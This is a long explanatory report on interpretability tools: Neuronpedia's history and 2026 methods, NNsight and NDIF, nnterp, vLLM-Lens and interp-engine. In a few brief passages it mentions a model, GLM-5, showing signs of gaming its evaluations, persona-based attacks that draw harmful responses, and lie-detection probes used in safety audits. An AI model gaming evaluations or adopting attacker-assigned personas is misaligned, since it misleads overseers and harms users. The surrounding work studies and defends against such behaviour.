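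The first version of Neuronpedia drew its content from two earlier artifacts, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). One was the data and code from a May 2023 OpenAI project in which researchers used GPT-4 to work out what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to, as the developer Simon Willison describes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The other was Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of the passages that most activate each neuron. A visitor could read a neuron's passages beside GPT-4's explanation and judge whether they matched.

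Often they didn't, so Lin turned the site into a role-playing game in which people tried to write better explanations. An AI model scored each attempt. It read the explanation, without seeing the neuron's real activations, and guessed how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some text. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the guess, the score is their correlation:

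$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Perfect guesses score 1, and guesses unrelated to the neuron's behaviour score about 0. Each score cost roughly $0.24 in 2023, and Lin at first paid for the scoring out of savings.

The scoring model often missed context. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after the name of a colour, the explanation "the word cat" could score higher than the more accurate one. So the fact that half of the players' explanations outscored GPT-4's is weaker evidence of human skill than it seems.

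Lin had hoped to use the scored explanations to train models that explain neurons well. Researchers who tried the game pointed out the more basic problem that many neurons respond to several unrelated things and have no single good explanation. Before the game closed, Hoagy Cunningham and two colleagues gave Lin about 3,000 SAE latents to add. The latents fit into the existing pages because a latent, like a neuron, has a number, an activation on every token and a list of passages that activate it most.

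### From latents to graphs

In early 2024, Joseph Bloom, who was then building SAELens, persuaded Lin to drop the game and serve researchers working on SAEs. The team kept the page for each unit, the AI-written labels, and the box where visitors could test a unit on their own text. It added steering and, in March 2024, an API, which lets other programs request data and run experiments. At the time, the team said it was cautiously optimistic about SAEs and that the site should help people find out sooner if SAEs turned out to be bad.

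Lin published the site's code in March 2025, after the site's team had put most major changes on hold for two months to prepare. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research the same month. The public data came to more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and other units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations.

Attribution graphs arrived less than three months later. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that users had already generated almost 5,000 of them. Neuronpedia already had pages for the Gemma Scope latents that appear in these graphs. A user who points at a node sees its label and can click through to the passages that activate it.

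Graphs also exposed weaknesses in the labels. The older labelling method relied mostly on the tokens where a latent was most active, and it labelled one transcoder latent "citation numbers". But the next token was always "8", so the latent was probably helping the model predict that number. The team wrote a new method that also uses the following tokens and the words the latent promotes, and it labelled this latent "say 8". The second label is far more useful in a graph, which is meant to show how the model reached its next word.

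The labels need upkeep too. In November 2025 the team used newer AI models to redo many of the labels for the first Gemma Scope, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Google DeepMind hadn't changed those dictionaries since publishing them 16 months earlier, but the labels that researchers relied on to use them had become outdated.

The Neuronpedia team based its graph format on Anthropic's. Using this format, groups that had written their own attribution code could display their graphs on Neuronpedia, so they didn't each have to build and host a viewer. Researchers at Goodfire uploaded a graph of GPT-2 small, and researchers at EleutherAI uploaded one of a small four-layer model, both made outside Neuronpedia.

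### Four methods from 2026

The first new method of 2026, which did not involve SAEs, came from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes. The study concerns the helpful character that a chat model normally plays but sometimes stops playing. The researchers recorded activations while three open-weight models played 275 other characters, such as a jester and a ghost. They subtracted the average of these activations from the average for the assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

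A program can monitor an activation's position along this axis and intervene only when it leaves the normal range. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as the lowest normal value, the intervention, called activation capping, is

$$h' = h + \max\big(0,\ \tau - v^{\top}h\big)\,v$$

If $\tau$ is 10, an activation of 12 stays the same, and one of 7 rises to 10. An ordinary steering vector would shift both. Anthropic reports that capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to attacks that give the model a new persona, without lowering scores on capability tests. On Neuronpedia, users can chat with Llama 3.3 70B and compare its normal replies with its capped ones.

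In May the team added natural language autoencoders, the pairs of models that translate activations into text and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation into the first model's prompt in place of a word. Their trained pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The descriptions tend to get the theme right but are less reliable about details. For instance, the description for a text on a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions.

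These are expensive to run at home because Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, the model that describes its activations is the same size, and an H100 chip has only 80 gigabytes. Neuronpedia runs pairs that Anthropic trained for this model and for Gemma 3 27B. Lin and Chanin set a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so a user can get descriptions for at most 1,920 tokens an hour. That is enough to study a few conversations closely, but not to screen a large dataset.

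In June, Neuronpedia added HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) aimed to let researchers see how a head behaves across a large body of text, as they already could with neurons and latents. The tool shows the passages where a head is most active and the earlier tokens it draws on, and calculates measures such as how consistently the head continues repeated sequences. Lin and Chanin sorted the 192 heads of Qwen3.5 0.8B by that measure and found one that, when a species name was repeated, attended to the token that had followed the same piece of the name the previous time. Neuronpedia has this data for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

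The Jacobian lens followed in July. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a way to see which words a model has in mind partway through its computation. The lens multiplies an activation $h_\ell$ by its layer's averaged Jacobian, $\bar{J}_\ell$, and then by the model's output matrix, $W_U$. Leaving out normalisation, the score for each word in the vocabulary is an entry of

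$$W_U\, \bar{J}_\ell\, h_\ell$$

If $\bar{J}_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this would be the older logit lens. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model correctly answers a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without writing out any reasoning. The lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

Users can also swap one concept for another and see how the model's answer changes. The team found this easy to overdo on small models, where swapping worked better when applied to fewer layers. During launch week, the team extended the display to ten more models and offered ready-made lenses for 36 models.

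### What the team reused

| Addition | Existing parts it used | New parts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, early 2024 | Unit pages, automatic labels, tests on new text | API, steering |
| Attribution graphs, June 2025 | Latent pages and labels, shareable links, API | Graph viewer and file format |
| Assistant Axis, January 2026 | Steering with custom conversations, pages for vectors | Capping, side-by-side replies |
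| Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | API, latent pages | Trained pairs of models, display of descriptions |
| HeadVis, June 2026 | Model pages, links to single units, embedding in other sites, exports | Attention display, search by measure |
| Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Model pages, inference servers | Fitted matrices, display of words, swaps |

The parts the team reused most rely on few assumptions about how a model represents concepts. An attention head has a model, a layer and a number, even though it isn't a direction in a dictionary, so HeadVis could use the same kind of link as the latent pages. People can also embed a head in another website as they would a latent. Each display is more specialised, so every new method needed a new one. The graph viewer, for example, is no help in showing a Jacobian lens.

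The team has also replaced the software on its inference servers. Chanin and colleagues report that several models ran on NNsight by January 2026, and according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site's models now run on interp-engine, the team's own software. Visitors could keep using the same pages because the rest of the site depends only on what the server returns. Lin had recommended this arrangement to people copying the code, who could use a different server if it followed the same specification.

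The game was the largest thing the team dropped. In May 2026 Lin and Chanin also ended the AI-generated podcast that had accompanied their posts, because it took more time than it was worth and confused people about what it was. Closing the game and the podcast didn't disrupt any research, since no one used either in experiments.

Neuronpedia carried over from neurons to SAEs and then to attribution graphs. Other researchers used its labels and file format in their own work. Chopra used the labels to study fine-tuning, and Kenney searched for recurring patterns in graphs saved in the site's format. Giuseppe Birardi wrote software that groups a graph's latents into concepts and used Neuronpedia's scores to check the smaller graphs that resulted.

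There is less evidence for the methods of 2026. Most of the site's work on them is demonstrations released with a paper, and Anthropic could have hosted its own. One exception is *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate tool on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It takes its method and code from Anthropic but its lenses from Neuronpedia, so its developer didn't have to fit them. This probably saved little work per model, since the developer says about 100 prompts are enough for a usable first lens, compared with 1,000 for the released ones.

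Anthropic might not have kept its own demonstrations running for long. Its HeadVis code, in the repository *headvis*, has a single commit and a notice that nobody maintains it. Neuronpedia's team ran this reference version on 37 models and was still updating it a month later. Similarly, Goodfire built an interface for steering Llama 3 8B with an SAE, and *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now opens with a notice from February 2026 that the interface and its API are deprecated. But the SAE that Goodfire trained for Llama 3.3 70B is still on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page, beside the model's attention heads.

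### A new method for labelling old latents

Lin and Chanin's informal experiment, which used natural language autoencoders to label SAE latents, connects the site's older and newer contents most closely. They gave the describing model a single latent's direction in place of an activation, with no text and no changes to the model. When this worked on latents in Gemma 3 27B, the description matched the passages that most activate the latent, and sometimes also the label that another AI model had written after reading those passages.

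It is odd that this works, because the describing model had trained only on whole activations, which are roughly sums of many dictionary directions. A single direction is unlike anything in its training data. Francesco Zaffino, an outside contributor, later changed the latent's direction to look more like a normal activation, and found that random quirks of the model then affected the descriptions less.

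Lin and Chanin also used the pair to score existing labels. Let $d$ be the latent's direction and $\ell$ its label. One method turns the label into an activation with the rebuilding model, $R$, and compares that with the latent. The other has the describing model, $V$, write a description of the latent, and compares the two texts after a further model, $E$, has turned each into a vector:

$$s_1 = \cos\big(R(\ell),\, d\big), \qquad s_2 = \cos\big(E(V(d)),\, E(\ell)\big)$$

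The first method's poor results are unsurprising. $R$ learned to produce whole activations from several paragraphs of text, so its output for a short label may not align with a single direction. The second method worked better, and it improved slightly when given only the last paragraph of the description, because Anthropic's models happen to put their comments on the current token there. Lin and Chanin call this trick extremely hacky, since other pairs may organise their descriptions differently.

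If the approach holds up in proper tests, it could make labels cheaper. Researchers usually pay to have a leading AI model read passages for each latent, and the result depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of passages. The describing model needs neither a prompt nor passages. But its descriptions can include false details, so a researcher would still want to check a label against the passages already listed on the latent's page.

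### Neurons again

The team was still adding methods in October 2026, when a post introduced a revised Jacobian lens and the Drift Calibrator, a user-interface research project with the MIT Media Lab. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, had earlier built a chat window there that shows users how strongly a chatbot's activations express various traits and how this changes over a conversation. Chatbot users are a different audience from the one the site had served since 2024, and closer to the general public that Lin had wanted to reach with the game.

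Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons, in a 9 November post titled *"Neuron"pedia and ICA Lens*. The post announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. The site's 2023 neurons came from one small model. Cammarata had argued a month earlier that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field believed, and readers can now check that claim against many examples.

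*ICA Lens*, the other addition, uses independent component analysis, a statistical technique much older than SAEs, to look for directions to which a model responds selectively. Its developers present it as something to try before paying to train a large dictionary. Both additions offer ways to do without SAEs. The release list also includes AxBench, the benchmark on which simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. The site's team trains SAEs and maintains the main library for using them, but this evidently hasn't kept competing methods or unfavourable results off the site.

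### Who builds it and who pays

Lin still leads the site and writes or co-writes most of its announcements. When the site added attribution graphs, Anthropic credited the work to Decode Research, naming Lin as Neuronpedia's lead and Curt Tigges as science lead and director. David Chanin, Michael Hanna and NNsight's developers maintain libraries that the site has used.

Neuronpedia's money comes mainly from philanthropy. Lin relied on savings for the early months, then had a short grant, followed by a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. The site's home page in October 2026 also listed Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic as supporters. Modal, a cloud computing company, donated the compute for two of Chanin's SAEs. Small donations seem to matter much less, since the only donor named on Decode's fundraising page is Chanin.

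Anthropic funds Neuronpedia and is its largest source of new material. Its staff or fellows made five of the nine releases featured on the home page in October. The partnership gives outsiders quick access to Anthropic's methods, on open-weight models they can test themselves. It also gives one company's research a strong influence on what visitors see first. Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University have releases there too, so losing Anthropic's support would be a serious setback but wouldn't empty the site.

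A small team can also become a bottleneck. In June 2025 Lin apologised for a backlog of outside code contributions that had built up while the team was busy with graphs. API use had just reached a record 100,000 calls a day, though a few automated scripts could account for much of it. Lin and Chanin later had to ask users to download the exported data instead of requesting latents one at a time.

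GPUs are the other constraint. In June 2026 Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models for live use, and each takes up memory even when no one is using it. Neuronpedia stores the results of searches and steering, so reopening a link doesn't require a GPU. Some older releases have no live model. On a 2025 copy of the page for EleutherAI's collection *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, visitors could browse the latents but had to ask the team before they could search with their own text.

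### If the site closed

Other people could rebuild a good part of Neuronpedia. Its code has the permissive MIT licence, and its README has instructions for running the website and an inference server locally. Ecosyste.ms recorded 98 forks (copies) of the repository in April 2026, but a fork takes one click, so this doesn't prove that anyone else is running a full version. When publishing the code, Lin warned that poor documentation and structure might keep people from using it, but also demonstrated an AI coding agent building a new steering app from Neuronpedia's parts after a single prompt. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, which should make an unfamiliar codebase less of an obstacle.

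Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, an early documentation page, offered complete exports for only some SAEs, and people had to email for the rest. By late 2025 the team described all of the site's data as publicly exportable, and they have since added the HeadVis measurements. The data takes up a little over 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Neuronpedia has also put 35 models on Hugging Face, including compressed versions of the models that describe activations. These models would stay available if Neuronpedia's own servers went offline.

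Links would be harder to replace. Papers and posts cite latents and graphs by their address on the site, and a copy hosted elsewhere would have different addresses unless its owners also took over the domain. Steering results and searches that users never shared would probably disappear. The new hosts would also have to pay for GPUs. Without GPUs, they could offer only saved data, much as Microscope did for image models.

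Such a catalogue would still be enough for someone who only wants to know what a latent in Gemma 2 responds to. But a researcher who wants to steer a 70-billion-parameter model or get a description of its activations, and who doesn't have several GPUs, would need somebody to keep paying for the hardware.

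## NNsight, vLLM-Lens and interp-engine: access tools built separately

NNsight and interp-engine, which Neuronpedia has used to run its models, do the same job as TransformerLens, but neither started from its code. Other groups have built similar tools. These tools give a rough idea of what people working on probes, steering and activation oracles would have had if the older libraries had never existed.

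### NNsight's intervention graph

With ordinary hooks, an experiment runs inside the same program as the model, so whoever designs the experiment also has to load the model and keep it running. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, or more than a dozen H100 chips. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) separated designing the experiment from running the model. Their NNsight library recorded an experiment as an intervention graph, which a user could save to a file and attach to the model later, on the same computer or a different one.

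A model's computation is already a graph, in which values feed into operations and operations produce new values. An experiment adds a second, smaller graph and two sets of connections:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

Here $V$ and $A$ are the model's values and operations, and $V'$ and $A'$ are the experiment's. The connections in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, carry values from the model into the experiment. The setters in $\mathcal{S}$ carry changed values back. The combined graph can't contain a loop. So an experiment can read layer 5 and change layer 20, but it can't use layer 20's output to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

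Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the". They set three of the values entering the last step of one MLP to 10, and the model produced "lie" instead of "truth". This intervention takes six lines with PyTorch's own hooks and three with NNsight, so the library saves little typing on a simple experiment.

NNsight's developers timed activation patching on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with NNsight, TransformerLens and two other libraries, and all four took about a third of a second for 32 prompts. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for NNsight, probably because TransformerLens was converting the weights to its standard format. The developers concluded that people with their own GPUs should choose a library for its features and ease of use.

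NNsight has since changed how it runs experiments. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* explains that in the early version, the values inside a user's block of code were placeholders that only defined a plan. According to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, the user's code now runs in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it requests an activation and continues once the model has computed it. Users can therefore print the real values or test them with an ordinary `if` statement, but they have to request activations in the order the model computes them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because the model has already passed layer 2.

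The block that users write, which begins `with model.trace(...)`, looks almost the same as it did in 2024, although much of the implementation behind it has been replaced. The same is true of TransformerLens.

### A shared service for large models

Once an experiment is separate from the model, it can run on someone else's hardware. Adding `remote=True` to an NNsight experiment sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service run from Northeastern University. NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded and runs many people's experiments on it, without letting any experiment permanently alter the model. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, needed a separate copy of the model for each user because it let users run arbitrary code.

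NDIF returns only the values that the user asks to save, so someone patching activations can compute the logit difference on the server and download a single number. Petals, an older service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, had to send the activations to the user for editing and then receive them back. In tests by NDIF's developers, the two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching. The developers also found that, for models with 3 billion parameters or more, patching was faster on NDIF than with NNsight running directly on a high-performance computing node. Loading time on NDIF was negligible for models of any size because they were already loaded.

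The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to give researchers a view of large models' internal computations that NSF described as unavailable in academia. NSF has committed the money in stages, and HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems* shows the amount committed rising from $1.6 million to $6.2 million. The GPUs belong to a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers and students need a US affiliation or collaborator to use them, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

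At the rate TransformerLens's maintainer requested in 2025, $9 million would pay for 150 years of his work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NDIF, which also has to operate a public service, train graduate students and produce teaching materials, but it shows how much more a shared service can cost than a library.

The argument for spending this much was that researchers were studying weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Much more capable open-weight models were available by then. TransformerLens had made small models convenient to study, but it didn't provide the hardware needed for large ones.

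By April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers as research using its service. It asks researchers to report their work by email and has a program that searches for papers "citing or using" NDIF or NNsight, according to the NDIF team's GitHub page. The list could therefore include papers that ran NNsight locally or only cited it, and it could miss others. Even as a rough count, 32 is modest for a service with this much funding. NNsight probably has more users than the service does, since people can run it without an account. Circuit-tracer is one tool that depends on it.

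### nnterp and the original model code

NNsight runs a model's Hugging Face code unmodified, so it avoids the copying errors in early versions of TransformerLens. But it also inherits Hugging Face's inconsistent names. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one won't run on the other.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) fixed this in November 2025 with a thin wrapper around NNsight. The wrapper gives the parts of each model standard names without changing the underlying code, so `model.layers_output[5]` is the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. The original names still work. TransformerLens took a similar approach with its bridge five months later.

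When researchers rely on the original code, changes to it can introduce bugs into their experiments. Starting with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers returned their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Before the change, a researcher could blank out a layer for every prompt in a batch with `output[0][:] = 0`, because `output[0]` held the activations for the whole batch. After it, `output[0]` held only the first prompt's activations, so the same code still ran but left the other prompts untouched. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

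nnterp caught this change on the first day, because it tests each model when loading it. It checks that activations have the expected shape and that interventions affect the output, among other things. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs. nnterp's access to attention patterns is also fragile, since it depends on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code.

Such repairs are routine, and even NNsight's introductory example needed one. In April 2026, the README for NDIF's *nnsight* used `output[0][:] = 0` to zero the output of GPT-2's first layer. By version 0.8.4 in November, the package page had `output[:] = 0`, with a note that a GPT-2 layer now returns a plain tensor.

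Dumas was an early user of NNsight and later contributed fixes to it. By April 2026, the NDIF team listed nnterp among its own projects. Of the tools built in this period, nnterp is the clearest example of a developer reusing an existing interpretability library's code instead of replacing it.

### Why large models strained the older tools

Companies serve large models with specialised programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which are far faster than Hugging Face's Transformers. They get much of this speed by rearranging the work, and the rearrangement confuses hooks written for simpler software. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains the main difficulties:

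- The server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so a hook receives activations without knowing which prompt each belongs to.
- It splits long prompts into pieces, so the activations for one document arrive in several batches.
- It divides each layer among several GPUs, and a hook on one GPU may see only part of the result.
- It often replays a prerecorded sequence of GPU operations, which makes it hard to insert code that captures activations only under certain conditions.

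Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified SGLang to copy the residual stream at a point where the GPUs had already combined their partial results. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines could finish in about six hours. The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Goodfire used them to train an SAE and later added steering to the same modified server.

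### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens, released in April 2026 from a UK government account on GitHub, handles the same bookkeeping for vLLM. It is a plugin, so users don't have to maintain a modified copy of the server. Its developers designed it for probes, steering and activation oracles. They wanted to study very large models because some behaviours seem to appear only there. Read and colleagues had recently found signs that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, was gaming its evaluations, and didn't find the same in smaller models.

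A user attaches an instruction, such as "save the residual stream" or "add this steering vector", to a request. The plugin identifies the tokens in vLLM's combined batch that belong to that request and applies the instruction only to them. One batch can therefore contain a steered conversation, one monitored by a probe and an ordinary one. This suits safety audits, in which researchers often question a model and examine its activations at the same time.

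For the main speed test, the developers generated 1,000 replies to prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on one GPU. They saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. These are their results, with vLLM-Lens's time set to 1:

| Software | Relative time |
|---|---|
| vLLM without saving activations | About 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
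| NNsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

The NNsight figure soon went out of date. NNsight's developers rebuilt its vLLM support in December 2025, according to the release notes, and were working on another version when vLLM-Lens came out. The vLLM-Lens developers attributed most of the gap to problems that the new version addressed. In a provisional test, the new version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The vLLM-Lens developers also warned that they had tuned their tool on the cluster they used for the tests, which may have favoured it.

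TransformerLens did much worse here than in the 2024 comparison, but the tests measured different things. The 2024 test timed a single batch of 32 prompts. This one involved generating 1,000 replies, which takes many passes through the model, and software that manages memory badly has to work in smaller batches.

vLLM-Lens can also spread a model over several machines. Its developers tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, using 16 H100 chips, and the full evaluation took under four and a half minutes. A researcher with only one or two GPUs still can't run such a model, however good the software is.

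The main drawback of vLLM-Lens is that it reaches only the residual stream, though that is enough for many probing and steering studies. Anyone who wants to change a single attention head has to extend it or use a more flexible tool, such as NNsight or TransformerLens. IBM's separate plugin for vLLM, *vLLM Hook*, also covers attention patterns and heads. In a demonstration with a small Phi-3 model, steering took 2.7 seconds with vLLM Hook and 25 seconds with Hugging Face's software.

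### interp-engine

Neuronpedia needed both speed and access to more of the model, since it runs attribution graphs and Jacobian lenses as well as steering. Its team therefore wrote interp-engine from scratch, with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance". *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced it on 31 August. The library runs on vLLM by default and lets users read or change activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names in every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4.

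Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, it finished about 7 times faster. Throughput usually measures how much a server can do with many requests at once, so the sevenfold speedup is probably a better guide for someone waiting for one result. The throughput figure matters more for Neuronpedia, where many visitors share a few GPUs. Lin says the extra speed lets the site raise its usage limits and host larger models.

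The team checked interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models against Hugging Face Transformers and other interpretability engines, and published the scripts so that others can repeat the comparison. They also found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped fix them. Rebuilding a tool duplicates work, but here it also gave users of the existing tools a new test.

### What the new tools inherited

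| Tool | Code from earlier interpretability tools | Other things inherited |
|---|---|---|
| nnterp | NNsight | Names from Hugging Face's models |
| circuit-tracer's second backend | NNsight | TransformerLens's names and results |
| vLLM-Lens | Probably none | Ideas from NNsight and Garcon |
| interp-engine | None, by Lin's account | Other engines' outputs, for testing |

Most of the code these tools share comes from outside interpretability. They all depend on PyTorch, and on Hugging Face's Transformers, vLLM or both. Their developers would have had these libraries even if TransformerLens had never existed.

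Naming conventions spread more readily than code. For each new model on NNsight, circuit-tracer needs a mapping from TransformerLens's names to the parts of that model, so those names are used even when TransformerLens isn't installed. interp-engine has a point called `resid_post`, which follows the same pattern as TransformerLens's `hook_resid_pre`. Common names make experiments easier to compare, although a new project could choose its own in an afternoon.

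Old outputs are useful for catching mistakes in new code. circuit-tracer's release notes describe tests that check whether its TransformerLens and NNsight versions give identical results. *candle-mi*, an interpretability library in Rust, compares its results with stored ones from Python. One set covers nine cases at three layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using transcoders published for circuit-tracer. The reference script calculates the expected results directly in PyTorch, so the test needs the trained transcoder weights but doesn't need to run circuit-tracer.

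The idea that spread furthest came from Garcon, even though Anthropic never released its code. Nanda modelled TransformerLens's core features on it, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues named it as one of the two systems most similar to theirs, and vLLM-Lens's developers planned a Garcon-style interface.

### Cheap software and the value of old code

AI coding makes it easier to replace a library, and interp-engine is the best example here. Agents can also extend an existing library, though their speed helps most when someone has already worked out where the hooks should go. The vLLM-Lens developers found that coding agents could add new hooks fairly easily, which makes the plugin's narrow coverage less of a problem. But the agents struggled to reason about vLLM's poorly documented internals, so the developers published an explanation of how their plugin works.

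Agents also make existing libraries easier to use. In January 2026, NNsight's developers added a guide of about 1,800 lines for AI agents and a technical description about twice as long. A researcher can ask an agent to write an NNsight experiment without learning the library first, which removes one reason to build a new library. Lin expects people to use interp-engine this way too.

An agent can write a hook in minutes, but the hook still needs checking, because an error like the one caused by Transformers 4.54 doesn't produce a warning and the results may look plausible. Researchers can compare the hook's results with those of a maintained older library. Hugging Face's own software is enough for many of these checks, since it provides a model's predictions and the output of each layer. An interpretability library is more useful for checking values inside a layer, which are harder to extract.

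AI coding reduces the cost of artifacts that need a lot of computing power much less. An agent could rewrite Gemma Scope's training code, but somebody would still have to pay for the training, and NDIF would still need GPUs. Access libraries have lasted better than most artifacts from earlier surges, yet they are now among the easiest to replace. TransformerLens saved researchers time in 2023, when they would otherwise have had to write the code themselves, but a similar library released today would probably save them less.

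## Whether the tools needed a crowded field, and whether they repay it

AI agents have made libraries easier to replace, but people built most of these tools before agents could do that work. The defence of past surges rests on two claims: that only a crowded field could have produced the tools, and that the tools were worth the research time the crowd used. The first claim combines several jobs that need very different numbers of people. Someone has to start a tool, someone has to fund it, users have to find its bugs and agree on common formats, and someone has to maintain it after the excitement passes.

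### Starting a tool

TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia each began with one person, and two people wrote circuit-tracer. Bloom seems to have written most of the early SAELens code. A later SAE project by Samuel Stevens appears to have grown out of that code. Ecosyste.ms lists 69 commits by Bloom in the later project's history and nine by two others who probably worked on SAELens. NNsight looks like an exception because the paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues has 20 authors. But the paper also covers a public computing service and a survey of the field, so far fewer people may have programmed the library itself.

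The founders also started these tools when the field was fairly small. Nanda began TransformerLens in August 2022, eight months after Elhage and colleagues extended circuit research to language models. Neuronpedia's repository dates from June 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a few months before the main SAE papers.

The SAE surge led people to start more tools than the field needed, and they would have had plenty of ways to train an SAE even without SAELens. A library called sparse_autoencoder dates from 27 October 2023, as Ecosyste.ms records, slightly before Bloom's research code. The OpenMOSS team began its own in March 2024, according to RepositoryStats' *OpenMOSS / Language-Model-SAEs*, and EleutherAI's followed that May, according to Ecosyste.ms. SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning by saprmarks* describes another, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller.

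Without the surge in SAE research, hardly anyone would have wanted an SAE library. The library therefore counts little in the surge's favor unless people with other aims use it too.

Gemma Scope depended more on a large company's hardware than on a crowded field. The number of researchers in the field may still have influenced how Google DeepMind used that hardware, since McDougall and colleagues gave other researchers' growing use of SAEs as a reason for releasing the second collection.

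### Occasional helpers

Many more people worked on these tools once they existed. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* cover a sample of 102 changes that 36 people proposed in one year, probably 2024. Meyer proposed 43 of them and nobody else proposed more than five, but people without maintainers' access proposed 55, slightly more than half.

That breadth wasn't constant through the year. In February 2025, six proposals in a row came from Meyer and Fabian, the contributor he was mentoring, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*.

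The other tools also combine a small core with a wider group, though the available figures measure different things:

| Tool | Founders | Outside involvement | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | One | 36 people proposed changes in the one-year sample | $13,000 requested for two months' work in 2025 |
| SAELens | One | 58 contributors by December 2025, including four named maintainers | Donations, shared with Neuronpedia |
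| Neuronpedia | One | 98 forks by April 2026 | Savings, then philanthropic grants |
| NNsight and NDIF | A university group | 91 forks of NNsight by June 2026 | $9 million grant from the NSF |

The contributor count for SAELens includes anyone who has changed a line of code. Forks are weak evidence of use, and the fork count for NNsight comes from *ndif-team repositories*. Decode's fundraising page covers both SAELens and Neuronpedia but doesn't give the size of their grants, so costs can be compared only for TransformerLens and NDIF.

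The list of TransformerLens contributors also supports the idea of critical mass, and suggests that a few dozen people were enough. It includes Anthony Duong, who became a SAELens maintainer, and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Two other accounts appear to belong to Michael Hanna and Clément Dumas, who later wrote circuit-tracer and nnterp, respectively. Several future toolmakers had therefore already worked on the same code. They may have learned from it what a good tool needs, or the project may have attracted people who already liked building tools.

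### Finding bugs and agreeing on formats

A small team can write a library for many models but can't try every model in every way, so users do much of that testing for free. For example, TransformerLens credits a user who wasn't a maintainer with fixing the wrong Llama 3.1 setting described earlier. In the release notes for the next version, it credits a first-time contributor with fixing a bug that stopped users from masking tokens and reusing saved computation at the same time.

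More users find more bugs, but with diminishing returns. Suppose each user has a 2% chance of noticing a particular bug in a given month (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of $n$ users notices it is

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

This gives 18% for 10 users, 87% for 100 and 98% for 200, so most of the gain comes from the first hundred users. Automatic tests like those in nnterp further reduce the number of users needed.

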